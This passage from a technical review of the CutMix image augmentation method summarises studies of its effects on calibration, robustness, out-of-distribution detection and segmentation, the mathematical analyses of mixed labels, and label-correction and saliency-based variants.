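CutMix did better than the baseline on CIFAR-100 and on corrupted ImageNet images, and slightly worse on clean ImageNet images. On ImageNet-R, it more than doubled the error. Mixup raised the ImageNet-R error by a similar amount, while Cutout lowered it to 14.6%. Mixup and CutMix mix labels and Cutout does not, so the mixed labels are a more likely cause of the increase than the missing image regions.

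Results on medical images are more favourable but noisier. Rao, Lee and Aalami (2023), in *Studying the Impact of Augmentations on Medical Confidence Calibration*, trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on skin photographs, chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and lung CT scans. Each dataset has two classes, such as malignant and benign. CutMix lowered ECE in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, for example from 18.1% to 12.9% for ResNet-50 on the skin photographs.

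On the MRI scans, CutMix lowered ECE from 34.2% to 12.6% for ResNet-50 but raised it from 26.7% to 34.9% for ResNet-101. CutMix also lowered accuracy in four of the eight combinations. Some of this may be chance. Rao and colleagues kept a fifth of the 812 CT scans for testing, so a five-point fall in accuracy amounts to about eight scans.

Neither Chun and colleagues nor Rao and colleagues compared CutMix with temperature scaling, a simple correction applied after training. Their results show that CutMix sometimes improves calibration, but without that comparison they don't show that it is a good way to fix calibration.

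### Segmentation and fog

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, such as "road" or "pedestrian". CutMix is a core part of several methods that train segmentation networks on partly labelled data, and earlier work had found that such methods can make a network's confidence much less reliable. In *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf and Ulrich (2026) tested whether CutMix caused this. They trained three convolutional DeepLabV3+ networks and three SegFormer transformers, with and without CutMix, on Cityscapes, a set of fully labelled street scenes.

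Besides ECE, they measured the share of wrongly classified pixels that the network marks as uncertain. A pixel counts as uncertain if its class probabilities are more spread out than those of the median pixel in the same image. This marks about half of all pixels, so marking the same number at random would catch about 50% of the errors. The table gives both measures in percent, first without CutMix and then with it.

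| Network | Wrong pixels marked uncertain | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-34 | 73.1 → 83.8 | 3.3 → 2.7 |
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | 79.7 → 84.8 | 3.4 → 3.3 |
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-152 | 77.7 → 81.7 | 3.4 → 3.4 |
| SegFormer, B0 (smallest) | 71.3 → 80.7 | 3.4 → 3.4 |
| SegFormer, B3 | 70.7 → 75.8 | 3.2 → 3.4 |
| SegFormer, B5 (largest) | 76.6 → 72.1 | 2.7 → 3.3 |

CutMix helped five of the six networks flag their errors as uncertain, by 4 to 11 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) improved in two networks, worsened in two and stayed the same in two. CutMix therefore mainly improves which pixels are marked as uncertain, rather than how closely a network's average confidence matches its accuracy.

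Landgraf and Ulrich then tested the same networks, without retraining, on versions of the street scenes with three densities of added fog. They report that CutMix helped preserve both calibration and the networks' ability to mark errors in most configurations, but had little effect on segmentation accuracy.

Each result comes from a single checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at one point in training. Landgraf and Ulrich attribute the largest SegFormer's poor result to an unlucky choice of checkpoint, because CutMix gave better averages over the whole of training. If the choice of checkpoint can reverse the result for that network, chance may also have enlarged some of the gains in the other five.

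They conclude that CutMix does not explain the unreliable confidence of models trained on partly labelled data, and suspect other components, such as training on labels the network itself predicted. Their results make CutMix a less likely cause, but they did not test CutMix together with those components.

### Why the OOD results conflict

Chun and colleagues report an OOD detection error for CutMix, but it is the 2019 result in another form, so it adds no independent support. Hendrycks and colleagues found that CutMix lowered AUROC from 77.7% to 74.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 79.7% to 78.4% on ImageNet. It made no real difference on CIFAR-10.

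One possible reason is that the two teams used different unfamiliar images. Both averaged over seven sets, but only Gaussian noise and the LSUN scenes appear in both lists. Hendrycks and colleagues also used textures, house numbers, other scenes, computer-generated blobs and a second type of noise. Scores can vary widely between such sets. In a separate test with a network trained to recognise scenes, their baseline's AUROC was 41.9% on blobs and 96.6% on house numbers. They report only the average for CutMix, so it is unclear which sets lowered its score.

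The training recipe can also remove the gain from CutMix, even on the same test images. When Chun and colleagues combined CutMix with ShakeDrop, which adds random noise to the signals inside a network during training, the OOD detection error rose from 10.95% to 19.82%, worse than the baseline's 18.05%. Hendrycks and colleagues used a different network, trained it for 100 epochs instead of 300, and used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of it during training. Any of these differences could have contributed to their result.

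### How the training recipe changes the effect

Chun and colleagues trained PyramidNet-200 with and without CutMix under four recipes, so their results show how much each effect of CutMix depends on the other techniques used. The table shows the change in each type of error on CIFAR-100, in percentage points, when CutMix was added. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Other techniques in the recipe | Common corruptions | FGSM | Occlusion | ECE | OOD detection |
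|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.7 | +4.7 | −40.0 | −3.1 | −7.1 |
| Label smoothing | +4.5 | −8.8 | −38.7 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| ShakeDrop | −1.0 | −7.2 | −42.9 | −5.6 | +0.1 |
| Both | +1.3 | −0.4 | −47.3 | +2.7 | −6.7 |

Only the benefit against black squares is large under every recipe. CutMix improved calibration in the two recipes without label smoothing and worsened it in the two with label smoothing. Recipes such as DeiT's use CutMix and label smoothing together, so the improvement in ECE from CutMix alone is a poor guide to their calibration. The paper gives one figure for each recipe, with no measure of variation between training runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

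Standard CutMix pastes pixels and mixes labels at the same time, so comparisons of this kind can show its overall effect on a particular network under a particular training recipe, but not how much each change contributed.

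## Mathematical analysis and experiments on the mixed labels

Researchers have tried to explain CutMix's effects by deriving mathematically what mixed training does to simplified networks, and through experiments that keep CutMix's images and change only the labels.

### Mixing as a penalty on sensitivity

In *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, Park, Yun and Chun (2022) worked out how the loss on mixed images relates to the loss on ordinary ones. Sangdoo Yun and Sanghyuk Chun had previously worked on CutMix. The analysis covers any rule that combines two images with a mask M and their labels with a ratio λ, so it applies to both Mixup and CutMix.

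The derivation starts with the label. Because the loss weights each class by its share of the label, training on "64% dog, 36% cat" is on average the same as training on a single label drawn with those odds. The network in effect sees a dog picture, labelled "dog", in which a random other picture has replaced some of the content. Park and colleagues then estimate the loss on the altered picture from the network's behaviour at the original one, using a second-order Taylor expansion:

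mixed loss ≈ ordinary loss + R₁ + R₂ + R₃

R₁ is the same for every mixing rule with the same distribution of λ. R₂ depends on the input gradients, which measure how much the network's output changes when a pixel value changes slightly. R₃ depends on curvature, or how quickly those gradients themselves change. The mixing rule affects R₂ and R₃ only through a weight for each pair of pixels j and k:

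a_jk = E[(1 − M_j)(1 − M_k)]

Here E is the average over random masks. In CutMix, M is 0 inside the box and 1 outside, so a_jk is the chance that the box covers both pixels. In Mixup, every mask value is λ, so every pair of pixels has weight (1 − λ)².

For a single image x, with gradient g_j at pixel j, the gradient term has this form:

R₂ ∝ Σ_jk a_jk · g_j · g_k · (x_j x_k + E[r_j r_k])

Here r is a random training image, and the formula assumes pixel values shifted to average zero. The sum estimates the average squared change in the network's output when mixing alters the image. Lowering this sum makes the network less sensitive to these changes.

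When λ = 0.64, the box is 0.6 of the image's width and height. This example assumes that a box crossing one edge continues from the opposite edge, which keeps the arithmetic simple. On each axis, the box covers a given pixel with probability 0.6, and covers both of two pixels 0.3 of the width apart with probability 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Multiplying the probabilities for the two axes gives the CutMix weights.

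| Pair of pixels | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| A pixel with itself | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 of the width apart on one axis | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 apart on both axes | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 apart on both axes | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Over all pairs, the CutMix weights also average 0.13, so CutMix has the same total weight as Mixup but concentrates it on pixels that are close together. Park and colleagues found a matching pattern in trained ResNet-50 networks, where CutMix reduced the products of gradients at nearby pixels more than Mixup did.

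The approximation came close to the true loss on a toy problem with two-dimensional points and a simple linear classifier. Photographs are a harder case because a Taylor expansion is most accurate for small changes, and CutMix often replaces a large part of the picture.

#### No single best rule

The size of each penalty depends on the mask, the network's gradients and the data. Park and colleagues conclude that no mixing rule is best for every task. To test this, they trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with two kinds of crop. When the crops kept 80–100% of each picture, so that objects looked small, CutMix reached 64.4% accuracy and Mixup 58.3%. When the crops kept only 25–40%, Mixup was slightly ahead, at 67.7% against 67.0%, a difference small enough that chance could explain it.

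The same reasoning could explain the robustness results. Noise damages fine detail throughout the picture, so the network has to rely on relationships between distant pixels, whereas a black square leaves fine detail intact elsewhere. In the researchers' own ImageNet tests, CutMix raised accuracy under occlusion from 55.3% to 71.5%, and Mixup raised it to 60.3%. On ImageNet-C, Mixup raised accuracy from 42.6% to 51.7%, and CutMix only to 44.2%. These results fit the explanation but are not a strong test of it, because earlier tests had already shown the same pattern.

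Park and colleagues also designed HMix, which pastes a smaller box and blends the two images outside it. It reached 78.4% on ImageNet, compared with 78.0% for CutMix and 78.1% for switching at random between CutMix and Mixup.

### The theorem on adversarial robustness

Park and colleagues also prove that mixed training limits the loss under attack. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- There are two classes, and training uses the logistic loss.
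- The network is of the ReLU type, built from straight-line pieces. It has zero curvature at each training image, and its output equals the gradient multiplied by the image.
- The network classifies every training image correctly.
- Second-order approximations stand in for both the mixed loss and the loss under attack.

Under these conditions, the mixed loss is at least as large as the average loss when an attacker makes the worst possible change to each training image, up to a total (Euclidean) size of ε√d. Here d is the number of pixel values, and

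ε = c · min( minᵢ |cos(∇f(xᵢ), xᵢ)| · E[1 − λ], minᵢ E[s(M, xᵢ)] )

The cosine measures how closely the gradient at image xᵢ lines up with the image itself, and s is a similar quantity computed through the mask. The constant c sets a minimum size for the images, c√d. (The theorem as printed gives this as a maximum, but the proof needs a minimum.)

The guarantee covers only small attacks. In a network of this kind, an image's size multiplied by the cosine is the distance to the point where the predicted class would change, provided the network stays linear that far. If λ starts out uniform, E[1 − λ] is one third, because the single-label step gives more weight to mixes dominated by the labelled image. The theorem therefore covers attacks of at most a third of the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training image, which is almost nothing if even one training image lies very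 close to the boundary.

Strong attacks can therefore succeed without contradicting the theorem. They may be larger than the perturbations it covers, and its bound applies to the average loss over training images, not to the loss on each test image. The approximation also uses only the slope and curvature at the original image, while PGD recalculates the slope at every step. These limits are consistent with the PGD tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which CutMix gave no protection.

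### Which features a network learns

In *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, Oh and Yun (2024) studied what networks learn from partly hidden and mixed images. (Chulhee Yun was not one of the CutMix researchers.) They model an image as a small set of patches. One contains a feature that identifies the class, such as a cat's face or tail, another contains strong noise, and the rest contain weak noise. Some features are common, some rare and some extremely rare. A two-layer network with two neurons learns to separate two classes.

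Such a network can fit a training image either by learning its feature or by memorising its noise. It learns a feature faster when more images share it, and memorises noise faster when the noise is stronger. Oh and Yun assume that the network picks up common features fastest, followed by strong noise, rare features, weak noise and extremely rare features. They then prove what each training method achieves:

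- **Ordinary training** learns only the common features. The network fits the remaining training images by memorising their strong noise, after which there is little error left to drive further learning.
- **Cutout** also learns the rare features, because it sometimes blanks out the strong noise and leaves the feature visible. It misses the extremely rare ones, since it cannot remove all the patches of weak noise at once.
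- **CutMix** learns all three kinds.

The network predicts at random on images with a feature it has not learned, so it classifies half of them correctly. Oh and Yun ran a simulation in which 80% of images had common features, 15% rare and 5% extremely rare. At those frequencies, their formulas give test accuracies of about 90% for ordinary training, 97.5% for Cutout and nearly 100% for CutMix.

CutMix's advantage comes from the mixed label. In Oh and Yun's model, each image's share of the label equals its share of the patches, regardless of what those patches contain. They prove that the loss is lowest when every patch from images of the same class contributes equally to the output, so even an extremely rare feature contributes as much as a common one.

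In Oh and Yun's mathematical model, a network trained with CutMix also learns the noise in its training images. This does no harm in the model because the noise in a new image is unrelated to the noise in the training images. But real backgrounds recur, and Oh and Yun warn that memorising noise could lower accuracy in practice. Their model also ignores the positions of patches, so CutMix swaps a random set of patches instead of a rectangle. Every feature fills exactly one patch, which rules out differences in object size. The theorems show how CutMix could help with rare features, but they don't predict how much it helps on photographs or cover robustness or calibration.

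### How well the labels match the images

In Oh and Yun's model, a pasted piece receives its share of the label even if it contains only noise. In *OA-CutMix*, Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026) measured how often something similar happens with real photographs. They used SAM3, a model that outlines objects named in a text prompt, to mark the labelled object in each ImageNet training image. They compared CutMix's area-based label with each image's share of the visible object pixels.

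The two differed by 21.5 percentage points on average. In 17% of mixed images, one of the two classes had label weight but no visible object. Usually the pasted rectangle contained only background (13.3% of mixed images), and the missing object received an average weight of 15.3%. In another 3.7%, the rectangle completely covered the first image's object, which still received 45.4% of the label on average. Mismatches were most common for small objects. Some of these labels are still useful, since a background of open sea is some evidence for a ship.

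Nauen and colleagues then left the mixed images unchanged and corrected the labels in two ways. The absolute variant weights each object by its number of visible pixels. The relative variant weights each object by the share of it that is still visible, so small objects are not at a disadvantage. Suppose a dog covers 20,000 pixels, of which 15,000 remain visible, and the pasted rectangle contains the whole of a 5,000-pixel cat. The absolute label is 75% dog and 25% cat. The relative scores are 0.75 for the dog and 1 for the cat, which normalize to 43% dog and 57% cat.

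The experiments used two DeiT transformers and two ResNets, trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The relative variant raised mean accuracy from 74.02% to 75.92% for DeiT and from 75.27% to 76.28% for ResNet. It beat standard CutMix in all twelve combinations of network and dataset, though DeiT-S on TinyImageNet accounted for more than half of the total DeiT gain.

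Nauen and colleagues also repeated the training with object outlines taken from images of other classes, and the results suggest that accurate labels explain only part of the gain. For DeiT-S on TinyImageNet, accuracy was 58.9% with area labels, 62.5% with the wrong outlines and 64.9% with the right ones. ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern, so about 60% of the gain in these two cases did not require knowing where the object was, possibly because labels based on outlines, even wrong outlines, are more often close to 0% or 100%.

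### Calibration and underconfidence

Correcting the labels had a larger effect on calibration. The absolute variant gave the lowest mean ECE, at 3.27% for DeiT (8.75% with standard CutMix) and 4.27% for ResNet (9.08% with standard CutMix). Nauen and colleagues also trained the same networks without mixing, which provides a baseline for standard CutMix's effect on calibration. The table gives ECE in percent.

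| Dataset and network | No mixing | CutMix | CutMix, corrected labels (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 5.60 | 6.14 | 1.79 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 8.20 | 11.08 | 3.37 |
| CIFAR-100, DeiT-Ti | 7.56 | 7.77 | 3.18 |
| CIFAR-100, DeiT-S | 19.07 | 8.92 | 3.78 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 18.26 | 6.93 | 3.11 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.46 | 5.26 | 4.19 |
| TinyImageNet, DeiT-Ti | 17.01 | 5.61 | 2.31 |
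| TinyImageNet, DeiT-S | 30.36 | 5.98 | 6.94 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 4.06 | 13.26 | 7.26 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-50 | 4.39 | 11.84 | 5.88 |
| ImageNet-200, DeiT-Ti | 3.47 | 13.15 | 2.73 |
| ImageNet-200, DeiT-S | 11.19 | 11.06 | 0.68 |

Standard CutMix lowered ECE in six cases and raised it in six. It lowered ECE when the network trained without mixing had an ECE above 11%, although once only marginally, and raised it when that figure was below 9%. Even with corrected labels, both ResNets were worse calibrated on ImageNet-200 than without mixing.

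Underconfidence would explain this pattern. If CutMix lowers confidence everywhere, it helps a very overconfident network but makes a nearly calibrated one underconfident. ECE does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. However, ResNet-50 trained with CutMix on ImageNet-200 had an accuracy of 87.7% and an ECE of 11.8%. If overconfidence caused the whole error, its average confidence would have to be over 99%, which is implausible for a network trained on mixed labels. Underconfidence is therefore more likely, as Chun and colleagues also suspected when they combined CutMix with label smoothing.

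#### The dispute over Mixup

Researchers have disagreed about the same question for Mixup. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) found that Mixup improved calibration on several image datasets, including ImageNet. The benefit depended on the mixed labels, since it disappeared when they blended the images but kept a single label. They got the lowest ECE with α between 0.2 and 0.4, and larger values made networks underconfident. CutMix normally uses α = 1, but Mixup's best range may not apply to it.

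Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020) tested deeper networks in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* and found that Mixup usually made calibration worse. Average ECE fell from 11.57% to 3.71% on CIFAR-100, but rose from 3.41% to 4.35% on CIFAR-10, from 2.39% to 14.22% on bird photographs and from 2.06% to 18.13% on cars. As with CutMix, Mixup helped where the ordinary network was badly calibrated and hurt where it was already close to calibrated. They argue that Mixup makes confidence change smoothly between classes, which does not ensure that confidence matches accuracy.

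Newer results fit this pattern only partly. In *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), Mixup raised the ECE of ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 from 3.61% to 6.87%. But it lowered the ECE of ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet from 3.18% to 1.92%, even though the network trained without Mixup was already well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, the Mixup network was still overconfident, so mixed labels do not always make networks underconfident.

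Luo and colleagues also compared Mixup with temperature scaling. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, Mixup lowered ECE from 13.59% to 8.68%, while temperature scaling alone lowered it to 2.93%. When they applied temperature scaling to both the ordinary and the Mixup networks, Mixup was better in three of six combinations of network and dataset and worse in the other three.

Wrong labels may also contribute to poor calibration. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2023) proves that the minimum chance of a wrong Mixup label rises with the distance between the two classes. In the paper's experiments, mixing only similar images gave better calibration than mixing only dissimilar ones.

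### Variants that change the images

Several variants of CutMix use saliency, a measure of which parts of an image matter most, to help the image fit the label. SaliencyMix pastes a salient region instead of a random one. PuzzleMix searches for a mask and an arrangement that keep the salient parts of both images visible. TokenMix, designed for transformers, mixes images in small patches and adjusts the labels according to how strongly each part of the image activates a network.

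Nauen and colleagues compared PuzzleMix and TokenMix with the relative variant of label correction. The table gives mean accuracy and the time to mix a batch of 128 images when training DeiT-S.

| Method | DeiT accuracy (%) | ResNet accuracy (%) | Mixing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 74.02 | 75.27 | 0.67 |
| PuzzleMix | 72.89 | 76.23 | 273.28 |
| TokenMix | 73.42 | – | 39.91 |
| CutMix, corrected labels | 75.92 | 76.28 | 1.03 |

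Label correction matched PuzzleMix on ResNets and beat both variants on DeiT, with far less computation during training. The mixing times exclude outlining the objects beforehand, which took 152 minutes for TinyImageNet on one H100 graphics processor, compared with 223 minutes for a full CutMix training run. The outlines can be reused.

SaliencyMix was not part of this comparison, but *S^2-FracMix* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) lists ImageNet accuracies for ResNet-50 from an earlier paper: 77.14% for SaliencyMix, 77.17% for CutMix and 77.54% for PuzzleMix. In these results, choosing a salient region brought no gain over CutMix, and PuzzleMix's more elaborate search brought a gain of 0.37 percentage points.

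Nauen and colleagues suggest that saliency-guided methods work mainly because their labels match the images better. The ResNet averages are consistent with this, but when they fine-tuned a pre-trained DeiT-S to distinguish types of aircraft, cars and birds, PuzzleMix did better than label correction, by about half a point on aircraft and cars and two points on birds.
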